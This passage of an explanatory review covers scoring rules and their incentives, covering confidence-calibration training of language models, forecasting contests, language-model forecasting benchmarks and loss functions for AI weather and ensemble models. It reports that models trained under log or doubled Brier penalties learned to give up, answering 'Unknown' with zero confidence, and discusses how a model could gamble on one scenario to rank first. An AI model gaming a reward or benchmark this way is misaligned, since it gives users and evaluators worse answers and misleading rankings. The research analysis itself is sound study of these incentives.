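The reward affected the error in stated confidence more than the instructions did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning, but on unfamiliar datasets its stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

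### Penalties that reward wrong answers

The size and type of the penalty determine whether a model earns more reward for its best answer or for a deliberately wrong one. Suppose the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score in the RLCR reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, then earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 65%. With a doubled Brier penalty, the cutoff is 50%.

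Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on four datasets. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
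| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty and the log penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where giving up most often yields a higher reward. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage varied between datasets in ways the theory doesn't explain. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy under both rewards fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. On another, it fell by only a few points, even though the model solved fewer than a third of the hardest problems. A log penalty scaled down to about a fifth of its size did no visible harm.

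The comparison also covers rewards whose expected value is highest when a model states its confidence honestly, but which penalize misstatements differently. RLCR penalizes overstating and understating confidence by the same amount equally. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating either 80% or 40% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues' "Brier-log hybrid" gives a stated probability q a reward of q if the answer is correct and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Stating 80% then lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 40% by only 0.038, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side. Other rewards in the comparison penalize understatement more.

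A model that always knew its true chance of being correct would behave identically under all of these rewards. Real models don't always know it, and the tilt affected their behavior. Across three small models, training with only a correctness reward produced the most overconfidence, which generally decreased as the rewards punished it more heavily. The one exception was Qwen 3 4B on a mathematics dataset, where many responses had an invalid format.

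Accuracy mostly stayed close to its level under the correctness reward. But on the harder mathematics dataset, the hybrid reward lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%. Rewarding honest confidence may make training harder even if it doesn't reduce accuracy at the theoretical optimum.

### When only first place counts

Even a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty if forecasters care about their rank instead of their score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance, and Bob believes 90%. The forecaster with the better score wins a prize. If both report what they believe, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event does happen, which she considers 80% likely,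 even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their actual beliefs. People whose private beliefs are well calibrated can therefore look overconfident. A decision maker who takes their reports at face value will be overconfident too, but one who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

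This happened in 2017, when the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

The best forecaster can also lose a ranking when everyone reports honestly. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and three people report 40%, 50% and 60%. The person who said 60% scores best if it happens, and the person who said 40% scores best if it doesn't, so the person who said 50% can't win. Witkowski and colleagues pointed out in the 2018 version of their paper that a perfect forecaster can have no chance of winning.

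They prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. With one event and the rivals' reports held fixed, any report leads to one of four results: the forecaster wins in both outcomes, in neither, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many possible reports but only four results, many different reports must do equally well.

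Their solution is a lottery. In a contest with n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so the only way to raise this chance is to raise their own expected score, and a proper rule rewards honesty for that. If Ann reports 80%, she expects to win 50.5% of the time. If she exaggerates to 95%, this falls to 49.4%.

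A lottery that gives the better forecaster a 50.5% chance of winning is hardly better than a coin toss. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can do better. With many events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the best forecaster wins then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This requires independent events, forecasters who believe that one event carries no information about the others, and scores with a limited range, which excludes the log score.

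### Whether ordinary contests are honest enough

Most contests add up the scores. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that exaggeration in these contests fades with enough questions only under certain conditions, though many organizers assume that enough questions are sufficient. Two forecasters will both report close to their beliefs if each thinks their chance of winning is between roughly 20% and 80%, and if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and about what the other will report. A slightly higher score then raises the chance of winning by a roughly constant amount, so maximizing the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximizing the score.

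Adding questions encourages honest forecasts by making the total score more uncertain. But if one forecaster is consistently better, more questions also widen the gap between the scores. Once that forecaster is far ahead, they can improve their chance of winning by giving forecasts that are too cautious rather than too bold.

Suppose a forecaster knows that each event will go a certain way with 90% probability, and her rival always reports 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when more than 70% of the events go the expected way. If she reports 70%, she wins when more than 60% do. With eleven events, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises her chance of winning from 98.1% to 99.7%. Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging improves her chance of winning no matter how many events there are, but the gain soon becomes tiny. With 32 events it is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so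 even a slight preference for accuracy would outweigh it.

Crowded contests are a bigger concern because a forecaster has to beat the best of many rival scores, which is usually high partly by luck. Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate in such contests. They suspect that an ordinary contest with enough questions still usually picks one of the best forecasters, but they haven't proved it. If they are right, an organizer could trust the ranking more than the forecasts.

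### Betting on one scenario

Benchmarks for language models that forecast events are also rankings, and their questions are rarely independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a model in September 2024 that has to predict political and economic events of 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election that November. An honest model would average its forecasts over both possible winners. A model that assumed one winner would do very well half the time and very badly otherwise, so it would have a better chance than the honest model of ranking first.

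They work this out for a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin first determines whether every flip in the series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2. The table shows each forecaster's average log score per flip, where higher is better.

| Forecast for heads | If heads are more likely | If tails are more likely | Average |
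|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second in both cases. More flips make this more certain, because every flip depends on the same hidden coin. The per-event lotteries don't reliably select the best forecaster here either, since their guarantee requires independent events.

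Nobody has shown that current models gamble like this deliberately, and Paleka and colleagues note that models' forecasts are often too inconsistent to follow one scenario. But even without intent, if dozens of models lean toward different scenarios by accident, the one whose scenario comes true will probably rank first, and developers may choose it for further use. Testing on several separate periods would help, provided each test also starts from a different date, because otherwise the same election could decide all of them.

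### Good at the threshold, bad in the tail

A benchmark can also rank models wrongly because its questions cover too little of the forecast. Many benchmarks apply the Brier score to a model's stated probability that a quantity will pass one threshold. This rewards an honest probability for that threshold but ignores the rest of the distribution.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Suppose two forecasts each give a 90% chance of exactly 100 cases of a disease. The first puts the remaining 10% on 300 cases, and the second puts it on 30,000. If 100 cases occur, both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.01 on whether there will be more than 200, but their CRPS values are 2 and 299 (lower is better).

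Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used both scores in *Is Capability a Liability?* to compare models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The models read a report on a computer-run strategy game and forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or population many turns later. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles of a distribution, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues then correlated accuracy with a general index of model capability.

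At the longest horizon, more capable models scored worse on CRPS for the four quantities that often collapse during a game (correlation −0.50). When the researchers derived threshold probabilities from the same forecasts and applied the Brier score, more capable models scored better (correlation +0.50).

The main cause was the 90th percentile. More capable models were better at recognizing rapid growth, and they raised their upper estimates to follow it. When growth stopped, those estimates were far too high. Their 10th percentiles were about as good as those of weaker models. Tests on other data support this explanation:

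| Forecasts | Correlation of capability with accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| All game quantities, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| All game quantities, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with similar drops | +0.61 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
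| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The reversal requires faster-than-linear growth that may end. Sudden drops alone don't cause it, since capable models did better on linear growth with such drops. The correlations were also negative for COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the 2008 crash and periods of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because growth had ended, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season before the vaccine. Higher upper estimates fit the large measles outbreaks better, but larger errors in the many ordinary seasons outweighed that gain.

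Telling the models what the data represented sometimes helped. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, the added context made no difference, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers to direct questions. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast for Brazil included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

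A few errors of that size can dominate a model's average CRPS, so the correlations may partly reflect these rare errors. A controlled test on Llama 3.1 avoids this by comparing errors one series at a time. On simulated epidemics, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter version and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter version. Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks add the CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

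### What calibration leaves unchecked

RLCR shows that scoring each answer separately can fix calibration, which is a property of the whole set of answers. A single forecast can't show whether a model is calibrated, because an event forecast at 70% either happens or doesn't. Penalizing each answer with a proper scoring rule still brought the stated probabilities close to the observed frequencies, at least on familiar questions.

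Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favorites won rather than 10%, but is far more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

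Calibration over a single period can also mislead. In the coin example, the honest forecaster says 50% every time, but in any one series about 67% or 33% of the flips come up heads. The honest forecasts therefore look badly calibrated, while a gambler who happened to pick the right scenario looks perfectly calibrated. It takes many separate series to tell who was right. Even then, a forecast of 50% for each flip leaves out that flips in the same series tend to land the same way.

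A model that is well calibrated on average can still assign inconsistent confidence to different answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question from the RLCR model, its confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar datasets, although at most one answer could be right. Confidence that is calibrated overall can also be too high for one group and too low for another, just as the classifier averages were right in total but wrong for each genre.

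Under RLCR, the most likely answer still earns the highest expected reward, so the ideal model answers yes for everyone in the 70/30 group, and only its stated confidence of 70% preserves the split. With three or more options, confidence in one answer doesn't give the full split. If half of a group chooses one option, "50%" doesn't show whether the other half agree on a second option or are divided among several. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) therefore trains language models to reason about distributions of answers instead of giving a single answer, as in RLCR.

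## Weather forecasts trained on squared error

Many AI weather models use the current state of the atmosphere to produce a single forecast map for each quantity, such as temperature, wind or pressure, with no estimate of confidence. Developers usually train these models to minimize the squared error at each point on the map. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trains one of its operational models, AIFS Single, this way, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The law of total variance implies that the forecasts should vary less than real weather, and in practice they do, with storms that are too weak and fine detail that is blurred.

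### A storm in the wrong place

Suppose 1 unit of rain falls on one of two neighboring areas and none on the other. A forecast with the right amount in the wrong area is off by 1 in both areas, so its mean squared error is 1. A forecast of no rain is off by 1 in only one area, so its error is 0.5. A forecast of half a unit in each area has an error of 0.25, the lowest of the three, although it is wrong in both areas.

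Goeber and Wilson use this example in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* to explain what meteorologists call the *double penalty*. The score penalizes the misplaced forecast once for missing the rain where it fell and again for predicting rain where none fell. To beat the flat forecast, the predicted rain area has to overlap the real one by more than three quarters. Yet Haiden and Lledó (2023) argue in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* that a slightly misplaced storm is more useful than no storm, because anyone issuing warnings would also look at the forecast for nearby places.

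For traditional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, the double penalty mainly makes comparisons unfair. An AI model trained on squared error can learn to avoid the penalty by blurring its forecasts.

### How much blurring is best

Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's environment ministry, derive the optimal amount. Rescale the real values so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the forecast have mean 0, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the real values. The expected squared error is

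σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ².

Multiplying every forecast value by the same positive number changes σ but not ρ, so for a given correlation, the squared error is lowest at σ = ρ. Because the real standard deviation is 1, σ is also the dispersion ratio. The ratio that minimizes squared error is therefore below 1 whenever the forecast is imperfect.

With ρ = 0.6, the best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.6 and keeps 0.6², or 36%, of the real variance. Its squared error is 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the same forecast at full strength. Weakening the forecast lowers its error by 20% without improving the pattern it predicts. If the correlation is below 0.5, a full-strength forecast has a larger error than predicting the long-term average every day.

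Goeber and Wilson reach the same result for physics-based models and describe it as a way to "cheat".

### Why fine detail fades first

A weather map can be split into waves ranging from thousands of kilometers long to close to the grid spacing. The squared error of the whole map is the sum of the squared errors at each scale, so the result for σ and ρ applies to every scale separately. At a given scale, the *amplitude ratio* is the amplitude of the forecast's waves divided by that of the real waves, and the *coherence* is the correlation between them. Squared error is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence at every scale.

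Coherence is usually lower for short waves because the same displacement matters more. If a forecast shifts a wave of amplitude A by a fraction d of its wavelength, the mean squared error is

A²(1 − cos 2πd),

while leaving the wave out costs A²/2. Omission is therefore better once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. That is 33 km for a 200 km wave and about 1,300 km for an 8,000 km wave.

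*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares these two wavelengths for a shift of 50 km. The short wave is then a quarter of a wavelength out of place, which produces a squared error of A², twice the error from leaving the wave out. For the long wave, the same shift produces an error of less than 0.001A². As position errors grow during a forecast, larger and larger features fade. The paper estimates that by day five, a forecast minimizes squared error by suppressing features of 500 km and smaller.

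Subich and colleagues observed this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The model quickly reduced the amplitude of waves about 400 km long, then restored part of it as its predictions improved. The amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close, as expected from the formula. Forecasts can lose much of their fine-scale energy even one day ahead. In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), two models that produce single forecasts kept only 24% and 47% of the real wind energy at the finest scale tested.

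### Separating strength from position

To remove the incentive to blur, Subich and colleagues rewrite the squared error. At one scale, with amplitude ratio s and coherence ρ, it equals the real variance times

(1 − s)² + 2s(1 − ρ).

The first term penalizes the wrong strength, and the second penalizes waves in the wrong place. But the second term also contains s, so a model can reduce its penalty for misplaced waves by weakening them. The adjusted loss replaces that s with the larger of s² and 1:

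(1 − s)² + 2 max(s², 1)(1 − ρ).

Weakening the waves no longer reduces the position penalty, and making them too strong increases it. With ρ = 0.6, the two losses compare as follows:

| Amplitude ratio | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The adjusted loss is lowest at the correct strength, whatever the coherence, and it still falls when waves are better placed. It has no settings to tune. It has to treat each scale separately, or a model might make up for missing fine detail by exaggerating large features. The loss still scores one forecast at a time, but each case is a whole map instead of a single grid point, so the loss can measure how much the forecast varies from place to place.

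### Sharpening GraphCast

Subich and colleagues started from the published GraphCast model and trained it further with the adjusted loss, using weather from 2016 to 2021. This took 26.2 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), while training a similar model from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They tested the new model on weather from 2022.

Their main result is that *effective resolution*, the finest scale at which the model behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart. The new model has no comparable loss, but its long forecasts have too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km. Because the two figures measure different faults, the eightfold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison.

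The new model was clearly better at forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones. The original made them too weak, and more so the further ahead it forecast. The new model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the ECMWF analyses (estimates of the actual weather) it was trained on, which are themselves slightly too weak. Errors in the storms' positions did not change. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true location, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

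At North American weather stations, the original model's winds were too weak across the whole range of speeds, while the new model's winds matched the analyses. The original model's temperature extremes were already realistic. Surface temperature depends strongly on elevation, which the model receives as an input, so training on squared error blurs temperature less.

To test the spread between forecasts, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts started 12 hours apart and valid for the same moment. The new model's forecasts differed more from one another, a welcome change because the original's were too similar. The combined forecasts also had a better CRPS, but a comparison with other versions, given the same additional training with ordinary losses, shows that the adjusted loss deserves only part of the credit. These are the scores at five days, where lower is better:

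| Version | Temperature | Humidity | East-west wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training, squared error | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training, absolute error | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| More training, adjusted loss | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

Most of the improvement in temperature also came from more training with squared error, and absolute error did as well or better on all three quantities. However, only the adjusted loss kept the fine detail, though it worsened rainfall scores in short-range forecasts, perhaps because rain is patchy and never negative and so is hard to describe with waves.

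### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Restoring a model's predicted pattern to full strength without improving the pattern itself increases the squared error. At a scale where ρ = 0.6, the error rises by 25%, from 0.64 to 0.80. The total error rises by a smaller percentage because fine scales account for little of the atmosphere's variance.

Subich and colleagues don't report the squared error of single forecasts, but in *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of loss on a model from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The root mean squared error rose by only a few percent. The forecast winds for Hurricane Ian became more realistic, though the model now tended to overestimate winds in extreme events. The new loss also created a false honeycomb pattern in the forecasts, which disappeared only when the training also penalized errors in the differences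 between neighboring points.

The disadvantage of a sharper model can grow with the length of the forecast. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, made a sharp version of Canada's AI model. Its coherence matched that of the squared-error version until about day five, then was lower at large scales. They also used each version to steer a physics-based model. Steering with the sharp version gave better forecasts at short range, but RMSE was up to 10% higher after day three in winter and day six in summer. Other settings differed between the two systems, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference.

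In May 2026, Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) put into operation a hybrid system that uses the squared-error version. Separovic and colleagues are exploring the sharp version for forecasts of up to 84 hours.

Drawing one plausible forecast at random would also restore the variability, but its squared error would be twice the minimum. With ρ = 0.6, the error would be 1.28, compared with 0.80 for the best forecast scaled up to full variability. Consistent with this, Separovic and colleagues found that single forecasts from a model trained to produce ensembles had lower coherence than the Canadian model at every scale.

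Evidence from the United States is harder to interpret because NOAA's accounts of its operational AI model conflict. The agency's *Change Log* (2025) reports that the model, which uses a spectral loss and new variable weights, now predicts hurricane intensity about as well as NOAA's physics-based model. But the agency's announcement of the same version, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, lists worse intensity forecasts as a remaining weakness.

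### Training further ahead

Squared error doesn't always weaken storms this much. AI weather models usually forecast six hours ahead, then start the next step from their own output. In *rollout* training, developers average the errors over many steps, often up to three days. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (2026), Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues fine-tuned versions of ECMWF's model with and without rollout, using squared error for both.

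The version without rollout predicted cyclone intensity about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours. Four days ahead, it predicted a central pressure of 946 hectopascals for Cyclone Mocha, close to the observed 944. The physics-based model predicted 959, and the version with rollout predicted 971, a much weaker storm. But leaving out rollout made large-scale forecasts less accurate, especially at longer range.

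The formula for σ and ρ suggests why. Most of the weather is predictable six hours ahead, so ρ is close to 1 and features at nearly full strength minimize squared error. Rollout adds forecasts for later times, when ρ is lower and weaker features reduce the error.

A separate correction can also reduce errors in storm intensity without changing the global model. In ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, such a correction cut the model's intensity error to about a third of its original size on storms from 2025.

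### What a sharp forecast can tell its user

A forecast can gain realistic detail without giving better information. When Subich and colleagues isolated the smaller features of one winter storm forecast, the original and sharpened models showed very similar structures. The main difference was that the structures were stronger in the sharpened model.

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, split the squared error into two parts to show what blurring changes. *Information error* is the part of the real departure from average conditions that the forecast fails to reproduce, and *noise error* comes from variation unrelated to it. In the notation used above,

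squared error = (1 − σρ)² + σ²(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.6, reducing σ from 1 to 0.6 lowers the noise term from 0.64 to 0.23 but raises the information term from 0.16 to 0.41. Bonavita and Geer therefore count a lower RMSE as an improvement only if the information error hasn't risen. Information error can't be the only score either, because exaggerating the forecast to σ = 1/0.6 would reduce that error to zero.

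Which forecast is better depends on how it is used. Goeber and Wilson compare a sharp but misplaced patch of rain with a smooth one spread over four grid boxes, including the correct one. The smooth forecast suits someone who is harmed by missing light rain, and the sharp one suits someone who is harmed more by false alarms. The smooth forecast gives no false alarms of heavy rain, but it also gives no warning of it.

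Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 10 mm for each. That suits a water company estimating the average flow into each town's reservoir, but a flood service that acts on forecasts of at least 15 mm would not act. A sharp forecast would put all 20 mm on one town, so the service would act, but in the wrong town half the time. Neither forecast shows that each town has a 50% chance of a flood.

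## Weather ensembles scored one location at a time

Forecasters can express that 50% chance by issuing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts for the same moment. Each *member* of the ensemble is one way the weather could develop. If 25 of 50 members put the storm on the first town and 25 put it on the second, the flood service can tell that each town has a 50% chance of flooding and that one of them will almost certainly flood. Weather centers traditionally produce the members by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Many AI models instead take random numbers as an extra input, and each new draw produces a new member.

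An ensemble can keep the strong storms and fine detail that a single forecast trained on squared error smooths away. But developers need a way to score the whole set of forecasts, and they usually choose the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is computed separately at each location.

### Credit for disagreement

If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome, the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds that defines the CRPS is

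CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_N, the integral equals

(1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first part of the CRPS is the members' average error. The second part subtracts half the average difference between members, so larger differences improve the score (lower is better). For a single forecast, the second part is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error.

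Suppose a town is equally likely to get 20 mm of rain or none, and 20 mm falls. If two ensemble members both predict 10 mm, their average error is 10 and they don't disagree, so they score 10. If one predicts 0 and the other predicts 20, their average error is still 10, but they differ by 20, so they score 10 − 20/4 = 5.

Small ensembles get too little credit for disagreement because the double sum also compares each member with itself. With two members, half of the comparisons are self-comparisons, so training on this score favors too little spread. The *fair* CRPS leaves them out by dividing by 2N(N − 1) instead of 2N², which changes the 20/4 in the example to 20/2. A model that draws two members independently from the true distribution then scores 0 when they differ or are both right, and 20 when both are wrong. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, so the average score is 5, which equals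 the CRPS of the true distribution.

The fair CRPS gives a two-member ensemble a perfect score of 0 if one member matches the outcome exactly, however far off the other is. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) therefore train ECMWF's ensemble model AIFS-CRPS on a mix of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

### Two towns, three forecasts

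Averaging the CRPS over locations ignores how the weather at one location depends on the weather at another. The two valley towns always get rain together, each with a 50% chance. A forecaster could build a separate model for each town, and each could have the best possible CRPS. But if the models drew their random numbers independently, half of the combined ensemble members would have rain in only one town, which never happens.

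*FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on chipmaker NVIDIA's weather model, makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose we draw an ensemble from the true distribution, then shuffle its members separately at each point on the map. Every location keeps the same set of values, so the average CRPS stays the same, but each map becomes a patchwork of unrelated weather.

Three other scores can register the difference. *Pooled CRPS* applies the ordinary CRPS to a total, average or maximum over a region. The *energy score* has the same formula as the ensemble CRPS, but it replaces the difference between two numbers with the distance between two whole maps. The variogram score takes every pair of locations a and b and averages

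(|y_a − y_b|^p − average over members of |x_a − x_b|^p)²,

where p is often 0.5. With rain coded as 1 and dry as 0, the expected scores for the valley towns are as follows:

| Forecast | CRPS in each town | CRPS of the total | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both towns or neither (correct) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Rain in each town independently | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
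| Rain in exactly one town | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The first column doesn't distinguish the three forecasts. The energy score does, but it gets only about a fifth worse when the dependence is left out altogether. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) also describes the variogram score as more sensitive than the energy score to wrong correlations.

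Lang and his coauthors ran a similar check with randomly positioned sine waves. At any fixed point, such a wave takes the same range of values whatever its wavelength, so forecasts with the right and wrong wavelengths had the same average CRPS. When they split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each range separately, the forecast with the correct wavelength scored best.

### The same 32 numbers everywhere

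A model trained on a location-by-location score can produce realistic regional weather, even though the score does not reward it. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, an ensemble model from Google DeepMind. In training, FGN produces two ensemble members for each case, and the loss is their fair CRPS, averaged over all locations, altitudes and variables.

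FGN draws 32 random numbers for each member at each six-hour step. These numbers adjust the network's internal calculations in the same way at every point on the globe, so all the variety in an output of 87 million values comes from just 32 numbers.

A model of the valley towns with a single random number z, positive half the time, shows why this might help but isn't guaranteed to. The model could predict rain in both towns when z is positive. It could also predict rain in the first town when z is positive and in the second when z is negative. Or it could make the towns independent by predicting rain in the first when z is positive and in the second when z is far from zero in either direction. All three versions have the same CRPS in each town, but only the first uses one rule for both towns. FGN applies the same network weights everywhere, which makes a shared rule easier to learn. Alet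 and colleagues speculate that, with so few random numbers, the simplest way to do well at every location is to learn how the locations depend on each other.

GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind diffusion model, learns the joint distribution of the whole map directly. On weather from 2023, FGN still had a better CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, by 6.5% on average. On pooled scores for regions from 120 km to more than 3,800 km across, FGN was better by 8.7% for averages and 7.5% for maximums.

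Better forecasts at single locations also improve pooled scores, so these gains don't by themselves show how well FGN captures the dependence between locations. But a model that treated locations as independent would do badly on regional averages, and FGN clearly doesn't do badly on them. It was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on getting the east-west and north-south winds right together. Its average cyclone tracks were about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's were two days ahead, though part of that lead comes from FGN's shorter time steps.

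FGN could have learned about dependence between locations indirectly, because the loss in the final stages of training covers up to eight consecutive steps, and tomorrow's weather in one town depends on today's weather all around it. To rule this out, Alet and colleagues also tested a single, smaller network trained on one step at a time, and it still beat GenCast in almost every comparison.

The shared noise may also cause a faint honeycomb pattern in some of FGN's maps, especially those of humidity high in the atmosphere. The pattern follows the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Alet and colleagues suspect that the noise's 32 numbers constrain the output slightly too much, making neighboring points vary together when they shouldn't. One of their training runs also produced unstable forecasts. They found the problem by checking how much energy the forecasts had at each scale,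 and replaced that run.

Designs without shared noise can also work. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) trained a much smaller ensemble model on the same kind of score, which gets its randomness by switching off random parts of the network. The variability of its temperature and humidity maps stayed within 2.5% of the real amount up to day ten. But for pressure patterns and surface wind, the members had 31% too much energy at the smallest scales.

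### Adding a score for each scale

Other developers change the loss instead of relying on the architecture. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) split each map into waves of different lengths and add a *spectral* term to the loss, which applies the CRPS to each wave's strength. One version of their model, ATLAS, uses 3,328 random numbers, compared with FGN's 32. They report that training with the spectral term was stable without FGN's restriction on the noise.

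For two towns, splitting the rainfall into waves means taking the sum and difference of their rainfall, so the term penalizes a forecast that wrongly gives the valley towns different weather.

However, the term doesn't capture where the rain falls, because the size of the difference is the same whichever town gets it. Only the ordinary CRPS keeps the rain in the right place. The term also scores each wave separately, so it leaves out the dependence between waves, just as the ordinary CRPS leaves out the dependence between places. A sharp weather front consists of many waves that line up at one spot, and waves can each have the right strength without lining up.

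This version of ATLAS was less accurate than GenCast in the first two days and more accurate on some variables around days eight to ten. Its ensembles still had too little spread. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that the error part of the CRPS influences training more than the part that rewards disagreement between ensemble members.

ECMWF's experiments isolate the effect of the loss more cleanly. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel fine-tuned two versions of AIFS-CRPS, one with its usual loss and one with a loss that scores large and small scales separately. The usual loss left false small-scale variability in the maps, and the two-scale loss removed much of it. The two versions had practically identical CRPS results, so a developer could not have used CRPS to tell which was more realistic.

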